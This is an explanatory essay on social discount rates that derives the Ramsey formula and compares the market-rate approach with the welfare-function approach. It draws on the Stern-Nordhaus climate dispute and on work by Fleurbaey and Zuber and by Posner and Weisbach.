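# The welfare approach to social discounting and the case against market rates

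## What a social discount rate is and how a welfare function produces one

A social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a government reduces the weight of future costs and benefits when making decisions today. Governments need one because the costs and benefits of a public project rarely arrive together. A flood barrier may take ten years to pay for and prevent damage for a hundred, and people alive today pay for cuts in carbon emissions that mostly help people not yet born. To judge whether a project or policy is worthwhile, officials use the discount rate to convert future costs and benefits into equivalent sums today. Economists adjust the rate for inflation, so a future pound does not count for less merely because prices will have risen.

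Economists have long disagreed about where the social discount rate should come from. Supporters of the market-rate approach take it from the returns investors earn in markets, arguing that public money could have earned those returns instead. Supporters of the welfare approach derive it from a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for society by the well-being of everyone in them. British officials call the market-rate approach "social opportunity cost" and the welfare approach "social time preference".

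The disagreement became a public quarrel in 2006, when Nicholas Stern, then head of Britain's Government Economic Service, published a review of the economics of climate change that called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. The Yale economist William Nordhaus had spent years building models that favoured modest cuts first and sharper ones later. Nordhaus (2006), in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change*, replied within weeks that Stern's conclusion came from "an extreme assumption about discounting".

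### Present value

Discounting is compound interest run backwards. *Debating Climate Economics* has the plainest case: *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) starts from a loan of £100 at 3 percent, on which the borrower owes £103 a year later, so that at a 3 percent discount rate £103 next year has a present value of £100. For longer waits the division repeats, once for each year. Two economists whom the British Treasury appointed to review its discount rate, Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, write the official formula as

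PV = (expected benefits in year t − expected costs in year t) / (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate and t the number of years from now. The multiplier 1/(1 + r)^t is the discount factor. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, offer a round figure: at 3 percent, $1 million in ten years is worth about $744,000 today. An analyst adds up the present values for all the years of a project, and the project passes if the total is above zero.

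The choice among respectable discount rates has a moderate effect over ten years and a much larger one over a hundred. A payment of $1 million due in ten years is worth about $870,000 today at 1.4 percent and about $585,000 at 5.5 percent. If the payment is due in a hundred years, the two figures are roughly $249,000 and $4,700.

Fleurbaey and Zuber, two economists who favour the welfare approach, ask how much a $1 investment must eventually return to be better than consuming the $1 now. The table below gives their figures for discount rates of 1.4 and 2.7 percent, and its last column applies the same calculation to 5.5 percent, the rate they associate with Nordhaus.

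| Years until the return | At 1.4 percent | At 2.7 percent | At 5.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.00 | $3.79 | about $14.50 |
| 100 | $4.02 | $14.36 | about $211 |
| 200 | $16.13 | $206.11 | about $44,700 |
| 500 | $1,044 | $609,848 | about $423 billion |

Both 1.4 and 2.7 percent are plausible discount rates for a government manual. The benefit needed in fifty years to justify a given cost today is less than twice as high at 2.7 percent as at 1.4. At a hundred years it is 3.57 times as high, at two hundred nearly 13 times, and at five hundred 584 times. Because the rate compounds, a disagreement that hardly matters for a bridge can settle the answer for a greenhouse gas. Greaves (2017) points out in *Discounting for Public Policy* that at 3 percent or more the discount factor is well below a tenth after a century and practically zero after two. An official who applies 3 percent to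 everything therefore gives almost no weight to effects in 2226. This is why the rate is so hotly disputed in climate policy, where a small change in it can separate a go-slow policy from an immediate and costly one, as Kelleher observes in *Descriptive Versus Prescriptive Discounting in Climate Change Policy Analysis*.

### Money and well-being

The word "discounting" covers two operations that are often confused. A government can discount consumption, meaning the goods and services people use, measured in money. It can also discount well-being, which economists call utility. Someone may think a headache in 2126 will be exactly as bad as a headache today, and so refuse to discount well-being at all. They can still consistently hold that $100 in 2126 is worth less than $100 today, because people will probably be richer then and an extra $100 will do less for them. The social discount rate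 applies to consumption, such as the $100. The yearly discount on well-being, such as the headache, is called pure time preference and written δ (delta).

In *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, the philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo (2021) warns that people new to the subject compare the near-zero rate from Stern's moral argument with the 4 to 6 percent rate from Nordhaus's appeal to markets. Mintz-Woo calls this a conflation, since the near-zero number was Stern's δ, the rate of pure time preference, and the larger one was Nordhaus's rate on consumption. The terminology added to the confusion, because Nordhaus's 2006 reply used "social discount rate" to mean pure time preference. The text kept this separate from the discount rate on goods, but someone who read only the abstract could mistake the "near-zero social discount rate" it attributed to Stern for his rate on consumption, which was 1.4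 percent. The abstract of the published article (Nordhaus 2007) used "time discount rate" instead.

### Deriving the Ramsey formula

The two kinds of discounting are linked by a short formula named after Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge mathematician who published a theory of saving in 1928. Two periods are enough to derive it.

Suppose that everyone alive now consumes the same amount, c₀, and that everyone in the next period consumes c₁. A utility function u turns consumption into well-being. The standard utilitarian welfare function adds up well-being across the two periods, with a weight on the later one:

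W = u(c₀) + u(c₁) / (1 + δ)

If δ is zero, the weight is 1 and well-being counts equally in every period. If δ is 1.5 percent, a unit of well-being next period counts for about 98.5 percent of a unit now.

Next comes the shape of u. An extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and economists usually capture this with

u(c) = c^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

or with the logarithm of c in the special case where η (eta) equals 1. The attraction of this function is that the value of one more unit of consumption is simply c^(−η). The parameter η, the elasticity of marginal utility, measures how fast that value falls as a person gets richer, and it stays the same at every level of income. With η at 1, a dollar does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. With η at 2 it does a quarter as much. The French economist Christian Gollier spells out what this commits a society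 to: Gollier (2012), in *The debate on discounting*, notes that at η = 2 one should be ready to take as much as $4 from people with twice the consumption in order to give $1 to the poorer group. With η at 0, a dollar is a dollar whoever gets it.

Now take a small project. Society gives up a small amount x today and gets back x(1 + r) in the next period. In units of well-being,

the loss today is x · c₀^(−η)

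the gain later, after weighting, is x(1 + r) · c₁^(−η) / (1 + δ)

The project leaves welfare unchanged when the loss equals the gain. Cancelling x and rearranging gives

1 + r = (1 + δ) · (c₁ / c₀)^η

If consumption per person grows at the rate g, then c₁ / c₀ is just 1 + g, and so

1 + r = (1 + δ) · (1 + g)^η

For rates of a few percent a year, (1 + g)^η is very close to 1 + ηg, and the product of δ and ηg is too small to matter. Dropping it leaves the Ramsey formula:

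r = δ + ηg

The approximation is good. With δ at 1.5 percent, η at 2 and g at 2 percent, the exact expression gives 5.6 percent and the formula gives 5.5. Greaves derives the formula in continuous time, where it holds exactly.

The rate r is the lowest return at which a small sacrifice now is worth making to increase later consumption. The δ part discounts benefits simply because they come later. The ηg part, which Gollier calls the wealth effect, discounts them because the people who receive them are expected to be richer. Here g is how much richer they become each year, and η is how strongly that lowers the value of an extra dollar to them. So a person who gives later well-being full weight will still discount money at a positive rate if the economy grows. If people were getting poorer, g would be negative and the wealth effect would lower the rate.

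The parameters do not affect the rate equally. Mintz-Woo gives the usual ranges as 0 to 1.5 percent for δ, 0.5 to 4 for η and 1 to 3 percent for g. At 2 percent growth, raising η from 1 to 2 adds two percentage points to the rate, more than the entire usual range of δ. Philosophers have written far more about δ, and Mintz-Woo thinks this balance of attention is wrong.

Readers who are not utilitarians may still have reason to accept the formula, because it does not depend on Ramsey's own ethics. Mintz-Woo points to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a welfare function of the same discounted form from a few axioms about how to rank streams of consumption over time. Other assumptions deserve more suspicion. The derivation gives everyone in a period the same consumption, which Greaves describes as "by any standards far from innocuous". It combines food, health and clean air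 into a single quantity. It applies only to projects too small to alter the path of the economy, which excludes global climate policy. It also treats future growth as known, which is why Gollier calls the plain formula "useless" over long horizons before amending it for uncertainty. Freeman and Groom, who recommend the formula to the Treasury as the core of its estimate, add that officials should not take it too literally, because it "is not an accounting identity".

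### Stern's 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's 5.5 percent

Stern set δ at 0.1 percent a year. He did not mean by this that later well-being matters slightly less. The figure stands for a small yearly chance that some catastrophe ends humanity, in which case the benefits would reach nobody. He set η at 1 and g at 1.3 percent. That gives

0.1 + 1 × 1.3 = 1.4 percent

Nordhaus answered with a δ of 1.5 percent, an η of 2 and growth of about 2 percent:

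1.5 + 2 × 2 = 5.5 percent

At Stern's discount rate, a dollar spent on the climate must return about $4 after a century to be worth spending, compared with about $211 at Nordhaus's. Stern recommends large immediate cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommends a "ramp" of gradually steeper cuts. Greaves attributes this difference in policy almost entirely to the gap between their discount rates.

The difference in δ accounts for only about a third of the gap between the two rates, though people usually remember the dispute as one about δ and the ethics of treating generations equally. Of the 4.1-point gap, 1.4 points come from δ and 2.7 from ηg. If Stern had kept his near-zero δ and only raised η from 1 to 2, his rate would have been 2.7 percent, the rate in the middle column of the table above.

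A climate loss that takes a fixed share of income grows in dollars at the economy's growth rate g, while its present value shrinks at the discount rate r, so its weight today depends on the difference between the two rates. For Stern the difference is 0.1 percentage points a year, and a 1 percent loss two hundred years from now keeps about 82 percent of the weight of a 1 percent loss today. For Nordhaus it is 3.5 points, and the same loss keeps about a tenth of one percent. Nordhaus illustrated the effect with the Review's own projections. In its high-climate scenario with catastrophic and non-market damage, the average loss in 2050 was below 1 percent of world output. It rose to 2.9 percent by 2100 and reached 13.8 percent by 2200, but the Review summarized the whole path as equivalent to losing 14.4 percent of consumption every year from now on. The summary figure can exceed every loss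 in the next two centuries only if later centuries carry most of the weight, and whether they should is an ethical question.

Nordhaus also objected that Stern's parameters were inconsistent with market returns. In a Ramsey model of an economy at its optimum, the return on capital and the growth of consumption can be observed, but δ and η cannot. Anyone who wants the model to match the economy can choose either δ or η freely, but that choice determines the other. Greaves gives an example with a market return of 4 percent, well under the figures of around 6 percent that Nordhaus collected. With growth of 1.3 percent, Stern's η of 1 would require a δ of 2.7 percent, while his δ of 0.1 percent would require an η of 3. His combination of an η of 1 and a δ near zero therefore doesn't fit such an economy. The arithmetic is right, but the objection matters only if the formula is supposed to match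 market returns. Fleurbaey and Zuber report that Stern later thought a range of 1.5 to 5 percent might be better than the exact discount rate he had used.

### Description and prescription

Stern and Nordhaus used the same equation in different ways. Nordhaus took r from the returns that investments earn and chose δ and η to match it. Stern argued for values of δ and η on ethical grounds and calculated r from them.

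The labels for these two readings predate the dispute. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) trace them to a chapter that Kenneth Arrow and five other economists wrote for the 1996 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Descriptivists rely on observable evidence, such as market interest rates, while prescriptivists hold that economists must use moral reasoning to weigh the present against the future. Arrow later wrote of an "underlying tension" between the discounting that everybody practises in ordinary economic life and fairness to later generations, and recalled that discussions with his co-authors had clarified matters, partly through disagreement.

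If markets worked perfectly and covered every future date, the market rate would equal the welfare rate. People would keep saving as long as the return on one more dollar exceeded the δ + ηg that expressed their own preferences, and the extra saving would drive the return down until the two were equal. The Ramsey formula would then give both the actual market rate and the rate a government should use. According to Gollier, actual economies differ from this partly because credit markets fail, people plan their own lifetimes badly, and future generations cannot sign contracts with the present one. Greaves adds that investors do not pay for pollution and other side effects, so what a project earns its owner differs from what it yields to society. When the market rate and the welfare rate differ, somebody has to decide which one a government should use.

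The descriptive and prescriptive readings do not correspond exactly to the market-rate and welfare approaches. A government following the market-rate approach can ignore the Ramsey formula and use a bond yield. An economist can also accept the welfare function but estimate δ and η from how people actually save, which is a descriptive use of a welfare formula. Mintz-Woo argues that even this takes judgement, because no single constant η fits the preferences of any real population, so someone must decide which approximation is good enough. Kelleher distinguishes five approaches behind the labels "descriptive" and "prescriptive" and finds three of them compatible to some degree.

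Choosing an ethical or a market reading does not determine whether the rate is high or low, although the example of Stern and Nordhaus may suggest otherwise. Gollier, like Stern, gives all generations' well-being equal weight. With η at 2 and growth at 2 percent, he gets an ethical rate of 4 percent before any allowance for risk. For the market rate, he uses the safest investment he can find, short-term United States government debt, which returned about 1 percent a year after inflation over the twentieth century. On these figures, the ethical rate justifies less spending on the distant future than the market rate does.

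## The case for discounting at market rates

Supporters of the market-rate approach begin with what else a government could do with its money. Kelleher, a critic of the argument, illustrates it with a climate project that costs $100 today and yields $1,000 of benefits in a hundred years. If the government can earn 6 percent a year after inflation elsewhere, the $100 will grow to about $33,900 over the century, and investing just $2.95 today is enough to produce the $1,000. Discounting at 6 percent makes this comparison quickly by giving the $1,000 a present value of $2.95, far below the $100 cost, so the project fails.

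Nearly all governments have debts they could pay off to save interest, even though few have a spare fund that earns 6 percent. One respondent to the survey that Freeman and Groom ran for their review wrote that "the clearest opportunity cost is simply to cut public debt". Their own example is a ten-year government bond in a world without inflation. The bond pays £2 every six months and £100 at the end, and it trades at £92.21, which gives the buyer a return of 5 percent a year. A government that discounts at 3.5 percent, the British rate they were reviewing, values the same payments at £104.45. By its own method, it gains £12.24 on every bond it buys back, so it should buy back its debt before it builds anything that returns 4 percent. Taken to the extreme, the same method would favour nationalising every private company, because future profits are worth more at 3.5 percent than at the higher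 rate investors use. Freeman and Groom do not conclude that the government's rate must equal the market rate, but they think results like these limit how far apart the two can reasonably be.

A poor investment often hurts the people it was meant to help. If a government moves capital from productive use into a safe project that earns less than the interest rate, later generations inherit less than they would have. Gollier adds that future generations would reject such a project if anyone could ask them.

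### Choosing projects and choosing how much to leave

Eric Posner and David Weisbach, law professors at the University of Chicago, base their position in *Climate Change Justice* (2010) on this argument. They agree with Stern that the well-being of every generation counts equally, but they want to discount at the market return because a project that earns less "throws away resources", in a phrase Gollier quotes.

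The two views are compatible because Posner and Weisbach treat how much the present generation should leave to later ones as an ethical question, separate from the choice of investments, which depends on returns. Suppose people today decide that they owe the people of 2126 an extra $100 million, and can choose between two equally risky investments, one returning 2 percent a year and the other 5 percent. Providing the $100 million costs about $13.8 million today at 2 percent and about $760,000 at 5 percent. If they invest the full $13.8 million at 5 percent, their descendants will have about $1.8 billion.

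On this view, someone who thinks we are leaving too little to the future should call for more saving, invested where it earns the most. Lowering the discount rate for one favoured class of project would only move money into investments with lower returns. More saving would also lower the market rate over time, because returns on new investments would fall as investors used up the best opportunities. Projects that once failed when discounted at the market rate would then begin to pass.

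The same separation applies to a household's savings. Present value ranks the ways of investing them, as the economist Jon Bakija explains in *Primer on Discounting*, but it does not determine how much to save. A household can reasonably turn down an investment that passes the test at the market rate because it would rather spend the money now.

Posner and Weisbach similarly argue that a climate treaty will fail if it also tries to redistribute wealth between countries, and that concerns about distribution should not delay an effective emissions policy.

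Economists have long used a test that separates efficiency from fairness. A policy passes if the people who gain from it could compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Discounting at the market rate extends this test over time. Suppose a project costs $100 today and returns $110 next year, while the market pays 5 percent. The people who gain next year could repay this year's contributors $105, what the contributors would have had by investing at the market rate, and keep $5.

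Another advantage of the test is that it doesn't require comparing one person's well-being with another's. Broughel (2018) criticizes the market method in *The Unsettled Matter of Discounting the Future* but shares its supporters' doubts about such comparisons. He observes that we assume a poor person values an extra dollar more than a rich one does, but the rich person might be Ebenezer Scrooge and the poor one a Buddhist monk.

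### When the market rate and the Ramsey rate are equal

People who care about total well-being also have a reason to discount at the market rate, because in an ideal economy it equals the rate that the Ramsey formula gives.

A household that can save at the market rate r weighs the same loss and gain as society did in the derivation of the Ramsey formula. It adjusts its saving until the two are equal, so its choices satisfy the same equation. In the derivation, consumption growth was given and r was the return society ought to demand. Here the market sets r, and the household adjusts its consumption growth to match. With δ at 1.5 percent, η at 2 and consumption growing by 2 percent a year, the household requires a return of 5.6 percent. If the market pays 7 percent, each extra dollar saved brings a net gain worth about 1.3 cents today, so the household saves more until its consumption grows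 by about 2.7 percent a year.

People differ in patience, but trade brings their discount rates together. Suppose the market pays 4 percent and two people both have an η of 1, but one has a δ of zero and the other a δ of 3 percent. The patient one saves heavily, and her consumption grows by 4 percent a year. The impatient one's grows by about 1 percent. After these choices, both would accept $104 next year in exchange for $100 now, and neither would accept less. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, prove the result for any number of consumers, without requiring them to have utilitarian preferences. Firms invest until the return on one more project equals the same rate. The market rate is then both everyone's own discount rate and the return on investment. A government that uses it does not impose one person's view of the future on others, since all its citizens already trade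 present for future money at that rate.

The proof requires strong assumptions. People must be able to trade every good for every future date and every way events might turn out. They must choose what they judge best for themselves. Markets must be competitive, and production must have no side effects, such as pollution, that prices don't reflect. The project must also be too small to change prices.

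Equating the market rate with the Ramsey formula takes one more step. In the example, one person's consumption grew by 4 percent and the other's by 1 percent, so no single g describes both. Economists therefore model the economy as if it contained one person, the representative agent, who lives forever and consumes the national average. Freeman and Groom explain that when the future is uncertain, this requires everyone to be fully insured against personal misfortune, so that everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, though some may be much richer than others. Growth must also be steady and known in advance, and the government must maximize the representative agent's welfare using the agent's own δ and η.

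If all this holds, the safe interest rate equals the welfare rate. Financial economists' basic model of the safe interest rate is identical to the Ramsey formula. Freeman and Groom do not find this surprising, because "investors are also citizens". Both theories describe people trading consumption now for consumption later.

### Fitting the model to the economy

Nordhaus applies this reasoning in DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), a model of the world economy that dates from around 1990. DICE treats climate policy as another kind of investment. Society can give up consumption today either to build factories and machines or to cut emissions and suffer less damage later. The same δ and η govern both decisions, so a modeller who picks them with only the climate in mind also changes how much the modelled economy saves.

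A textbook formula shows the size of the effect. In a Ramsey economy with steady growth and a constant population, the share of output that goes into investment is

saving rate = a · (g + d) / (r + d)

where a is the share of output that capital earns and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. DICE sets a at 30 percent. With d at 10 percent and growth at 2 percent, Nordhaus's discount rate of 5.5 percent goes with a saving rate of about 23 percent. Stern's δ of 0.1 percent and η of 1 give a discount rate of 2.1 percent at the same growth, and a saving rate of about 30 percent. A model with Stern's values therefore describes a world that invests over a quarter more than one with Nordhaus's. Its advice on emissions comes bundled with the advice that everybody should save much more of everything.

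Governments that follow only the climate advice may do worse than the model predicts. Freeman and Groom cite a 2018 study by the economist Lint Barrage of a government that discounts at less than the return on capital. By that government's standard, the whole economy invests too little, and correcting this requires subsidies for ordinary capital. Without those subsidies, the government's best carbon tax is lower.

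Nordhaus proposes starting from the returns that investments actually earn. In a passage Kelleher quotes, he writes that the interest rates "prescribed by philosophers, economists, or the British government are irrelevant" to choosing the discount rate. Actual returns determine only the combination of δ and η, so the modeller has to choose the two together.

Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, call δ and η "normative parameters" but set them to match market interest rates, risks and returns on capital. This method can lower the discount rate as well as raise it. Market rates had declined since the 2016 version of DICE, so they cut δ from 1.5 to 1 percent and raised η from 1.45 to 1.5. The average discount rate for 2020 to 2100 fell from 4.2 to 3.9 percent. In the new version, the rate drops from 4.5 to 3.4 percent over that period, which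 by the Ramsey formula corresponds to growth slowing from about 2.3 to 1.6 percent a year.

DICE therefore uses a positive δ to reproduce the economy as it is, not to express a judgement that future people matter less. Barrage and Nordhaus say they are not defending the present distribution of income across places or generations, just as a marine biologist passes no moral judgement on what whales eat.

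### Which market return

Markets offer many returns, so supporters of discounting at market rates still have to choose among them. Gollier compiles the average yearly returns, after inflation, that investors earned between 1900 and 2006 on assets including bills, which are government debt due within about a year, and ten-year bonds.

| Country | Shares | Bonds | Bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
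| United Kingdom | 5.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Sweden | 7.9% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| France | 3.7% | −0.3% | −2.9% |

On the American figures, $1,000 due in fifty years is worth about $608 today if discounted at the return on bills and about $41 if discounted at the return on shares.

Much of the gap compensates investors for risk. Shares do badly in a slump, when people can least afford a loss, so investors hold them only if they expect a higher return. Tax widens the gap. A company's investment may earn 7 percent, but taxes on profits and dividends take part of that before it reaches the saver. Society still gets the full 7 percent, because the tax pays for public spending.

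One school of economists therefore asks where the money for a project comes from. If taxpayers would otherwise have spent it, society gives up consumption, and the cost of waiting is the lower return that savers accept. If firms would otherwise have invested it, society gives up the whole pre-tax return on capital. Broughel explains how supporters average the two. He uses the rates in the American government's 2003 guidance, 3 percent for displaced consumption and 7 percent for displaced investment, and a project that draws on each equally:

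0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 5 percent

In his example, the project costs $1 billion and produces $4 billion in benefits thirty years later, half in lives saved and half in cash. At a 5 percent discount rate, the benefits are worth $926 million today, so the project narrowly fails the cost-benefit test. They would be worth about $1.65 billion at 3 percent and about $525 million at 7 percent.

Another school takes its rule from finance and compares each project with an investment of similar risk. It starts from the safe rate and adds a premium that depends on how closely the project's benefits follow the fortunes of the economy. Economists call this closeness beta:

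discount rate = safe rate + beta × market risk premium

A beta of 1 means that a project is as risky as the economy's investments in general, and a beta of 0 means that its risks have nothing to do with the market. DICE now works this way. Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, the journal version of their paper, take a safe rate of 2 percent and a risk premium of 5 percent. They judge that spending on the climate has a beta of 0.5, which gives

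2 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.5 percent

in the near term, with lower rates later. To hold a climate project to the full 7 percent would be to compare it with investments twice as exposed to the market.

For the same reason, a bond that repays in two years is a poor guide to the discount rate for a tunnel that lasts forty. On 31 March 2026, inflation-linked British government bonds yielded −0.48 percent a year over two and a half years and 2.17 percent over twenty-five. In principle, an analyst should discount each year's benefit at the yield for that year. Freeman and Groom describe a shortcut from the British actuaries' professional body, which applies the yield for the average wait to every year's benefit. If a project pays £1 a year from the third year to the twelfth, the average wait is 7.5 years, and the yield for that term was 1.04 percent. The shortcut values the project at £9.25, compared with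 £9.20 from the year-by-year calculation.

The measure of inflation has to match as well. These bonds follow the Retail Price Index, while Treasury appraisals use the broader GDP deflator. Official forecasts in March 2026 had the Retail Price Index rising 2.9 percent a year from 2027 to 2029 and the GDP deflator rising 1.9 percent. Over those years, a bond that yields 1 percent above the Retail Price Index yields about 2 percent above the GDP deflator.

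For benefits that arrive after the longest bonds mature, an investor would have to buy one bond and then reinvest the proceeds at a rate nobody yet knows. Posner and Weisbach follow the economist Martin Weitzman's 1998 proposal to calculate the present value at each possible rate and average the results. If the rate over the next century is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent, a benefit of $1 million in a hundred years is worth either about $370,000 or about $7,600 today, and the average is about $189,000. The single rate that gives this value is 1.7 percent, well below the 3 percent midpoint. The market-rate approach can therefore also lead to low rates for the distant future.

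### A rate that others can check

Officials can look up inflation-adjusted bond yields, which the Bank of England publishes every day. Freeman and Groom count this as a major advantage over the Ramsey formula. They point out that nobody ever observes the true welfare rate, even afterwards, so economists cannot improve their welfare models by comparing old estimates with what happened. They also find the evidence on δ surprisingly sparse.

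Deborah Lucas, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks using market rates helps accountability. Market prices combine what very many people know and want, and an auditor can check them without anyone first having to agree on whether people are rational or how much weight each group deserves. In her view, discount rates that come from models leave much of the decision to analysts who answer to almost no one. A minister who wants a railway may find an expert willing to defend a lower δ, but will have more trouble disputing a published bond yield.

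Taking the rate from a common source also keeps departments consistent. If the transport ministry discounted at 2 percent and the health ministry at 6, the government would build roads that return 3 percent and turn down equally risky clinics that return 5. It could gain by moving money from the roads to the clinics. British governments once set a "test discount rate" for the nationalised industries out of concern about a similar waste, because those industries were earning less than private firms.

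Scottish Water, for example, belongs to the state, so the Treasury's discount rate of 3.5 percent after inflation applies to its investments. Thames Water is private, and a regulator sets the return its investors may earn. Regulators currently allow water companies about 4 percent after inflation. If a discount rate depends only on how long a project lasts and how risky it is, then a reservoir worth building in Scotland should also be worth building on the Thames, whoever owns it.

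## The case for deriving the rate from social welfare

In the welfare approach, the government evaluates a project by whether it leads to a better outcome under its social welfare function, and the discount rate follows from that evaluation. It starts with the people affected, such as those who pay for a reservoir's water and those who drink it. Supporters of the market-rate approach don't consider these people when they compare a reservoir in Scotland with one on the Thames.

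Fleurbaey and Zuber worked out the method in two papers. They wrote the first as a reply to Posner and Weisbach for a workshop in Chicago in May 2012, and they thank Weisbach for encouraging them to look at risky returns. The second, *Discounting, Risk and Inequality* (2013; published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2015), presents the general theory and extends the method to a wide range of welfare functions.

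### The investment test

Take a very small investment. One person gives up $1 now, and another person receives (1 + R)^t dollars t years later, where R is the yearly return on the project. Let Wᵢ be the amount by which social welfare rises if the payer has one more dollar to consume, and Wⱼ the same amount for the recipient. Fleurbaey and Zuber call this the "social priority" of a person's consumption. The investment changes welfare by

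(1 + R)^t × Wⱼ − Wᵢ

They define the discount rate r as the return at which this change is exactly zero:

(1 + r)^t = Wᵢ / Wⱼ

The government should invest if R is greater than r.

Suppose the payer consumes $20,000 a year and the recipient, fifty years from now, will consume $40,000. If η is 1 and there is no pure time preference, an extra dollar does twice as much good for the payer as for the recipient. Each dollar invested must therefore grow to at least $2, which takes a return of 1.4 percent a year. A $1,000 project that returns 2 percent a year passes because it gives the recipient about $2,690, more than the $2,000 required. If η is 2, the extra dollar does four times as much good for the payer, the discount rate is 2.8 percent, and the same project fails because the recipient would have to get $4,000.

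The fifty years matter only when the ratio of 2 or 4 is converted into a yearly rate. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *To Discount or Not to Discount?*, a chapter mainly about health, call the yearly form "just a convention". They treat a discount factor as a comparison of how much good a dollar does for two people, and the same comparison would apply to a transfer between two people alive today. Time matters in its own right only if the welfare function includes pure time preference.

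The Ramsey formula is the special case in which everyone in a period consumes the same amount and the government adds up discounted utilities. The test also works with other welfare functions, including ones that give priority to the worst off. For an actual project with many payers and recipients, the government weights each person's social priority by their share of the cost or benefit, and averages over possible futures. Two projects of equal length can therefore have different discount rates because different people pay for them or gain from them. The rate can be negative in some cases, and Fleurbaey and Zuber think climate policy is one of them.

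### What market returns are for

The return R and the discount rate r are easy to confuse because both are yearly percentages attached to the same project. R depends on what the project produces, while r depends on who pays, who benefits and how well off they are. Fleurbaey and Zuber warn against mistaking r for the project's internal rate of return, which is the discount rate at which its net present value is zero. If two flood walls are paid for by the same people and benefit the same people, in the same circumstances, the discount rate is 1.4 percent for both, even if one returns 1 percent and the other 5 percent.

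A market return is a possible value of R. Suppose the government in the example can either spend $1,000 on a project that returns 3 percent or invest it in the market at 4 percent for the same recipient. After fifty years the project yields about $4,380 and the market investment about $7,110. At the welfare rate of 1.4 percent, their present values are about $2,190 and $3,550. Both exceed the $1,000 cost, but if the government can afford only one, it should choose the market investment, as Posner and Weisbach would advise. Fleurbaey and Zuber can therefore claim to account for opportunity cost without discounting at the market rate.

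The two methods disagree when the market investment would not happen. If the payer would otherwise spend the $1,000, the 3 percent project raises welfare. A government that discounts at 4 percent values the project's benefit at about $620 and rejects the project.

Market returns also have some influence on r, mainly over short periods, because people live for many years and save for their own later lives. If the same person pays for an investment and benefits from it, the discount rate is the rate at which that person trades present for future consumption. Society, as Fleurbaey and Zuber put it, "does not interfere", and financial markets provide good evidence of that rate. When the payer and the recipient belong to different generations, the discount rate is a weighted average of people's own rates and a rate between generations, which compares the good an extra dollar would do at the start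 of each person's life.

The weights depend on how far away the benefit is. Suppose the payer is at the start of her life and the recipient will be thirty when the benefit arrives. People discount their own future consumption at 4 percent, and the rate between generations is 1.5 percent. If the benefit arrives after thirty years, the two people were born at the same time and the discount rate is 4 percent. After fifty years, people's own rate has a weight of 60 percent and the discount rate is 3 percent. After two hundred years, the weight is 15 percent and the discount rate is about 1.9 percent. On this account, a government can rely on market rates when it repairs a road, but they are little help in deciding what it should spend to protect people in 2226.

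### How much to invest

Fleurbaey and Zuber argue that a welfare function determines both which investments to choose and how large a legacy to leave, questions that Posner and Weisbach treat separately.

The market rate cannot determine how much to leave to future generations. If a government invests money at 4 percent and discounts the proceeds at 4 percent, the net present value is zero whether it invests $100 or $10,000, so by this measure no amount is better than any other.

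A discount rate derived from a welfare function rises as the investment grows, because each extra dollar makes the payer a little poorer and the recipient richer, which raises the payer's social priority relative to the recipient's. In the example, the rate starts at 1.4 percent, and the government should continue investing in the market until it reaches the market rate of 4 percent. With η at 1, that happens when the payer has given up about $7,190 of her $20,000. The recipient then consumes about $91,000, roughly seven times as much as the payer, and investing one more dollar would do no more good than letting the payer keep it. At that point, the 3 percent project fails by both methods. Fleurbaey and Zuber stress that the two rates coincide only at this optimum, and they see little reason to think that actual economies have reached it.

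With η at 2, the payer should give up only about $1,360. The method therefore determines how much to invest only for someone who has already chosen a welfare function, and a government that cannot decide between an η of 1 and an η of 2 will be just as unsure how much to invest. Posner and Weisbach's procedure has the same difficulty, because deciding on ethical grounds what the present owes the future requires comparing the good a dollar does now with the good it will do later, and δ and η are a way to express that comparison.

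If a government following Posner and Weisbach decided on the right legacy and then provided it, the two procedures would give the same result. They give different results if the government decides that it ought to leave more but fails to save. Discounting at the market rate would still rule out the 3 percent project, although the project would bring the legacy closer to what the government thinks it owes. Posner and Weisbach would want the government to save more at 4 percent instead, which is better if it is able to do so.

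### Why matching the market needs an ethical defence

Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that Stern, Nordhaus and their main critics in the climate dispute all used the same discounted utilitarian welfare function and disagreed only about its parameters. Fleurbaey and Zuber hold that choosing between ethical and market values for δ and η is itself "an ethical choice", because anyone who uses a welfare function to evaluate policy has to justify it as a standard.

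Fitting δ and η to market returns describes behaviour as long as economists use the model only to predict how much people will save. When they use the fitted function to calculate the best carbon tax, it becomes a standard for what society ought to do, and its fit to the data doesn't show that the standard is a good one. Barrage and Nordhaus's comparison with a marine biologist who studies whales suits forecasting with their model, but recommending a tax needs a further justification.

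Supporters of market calibration can argue that a government should respect how its citizens trade present for future consumption, or that climate policy shouldn't rest on values that nobody applies to pensions and factories. These are moral or political arguments, and they may be good ones. But an opponent can answer that people's savings reflect how they treat their own future consumption, which may differ from what they think they owe to strangers a century from now.

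People who call their parameters ethical must justify them too, and Stern's η of 1 needs as much defence as Nordhaus's 2. Fleurbaey and Zuber think that every welfare function economists have proposed has drawbacks, so their general paper describes what the discount rates derived from all of them have in common instead of defending any particular function.

### The welfare function in cost-benefit analysis

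Fleurbaey and Zuber's method resembles the theory that Nicholas Stern helped write two decades before his climate review. Drèze and Stern (1987), in *The Theory of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argue that anyone evaluating a public project needs a model to predict its consequences and an objective function to rank them. Their objective function is the social welfare function that the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s.

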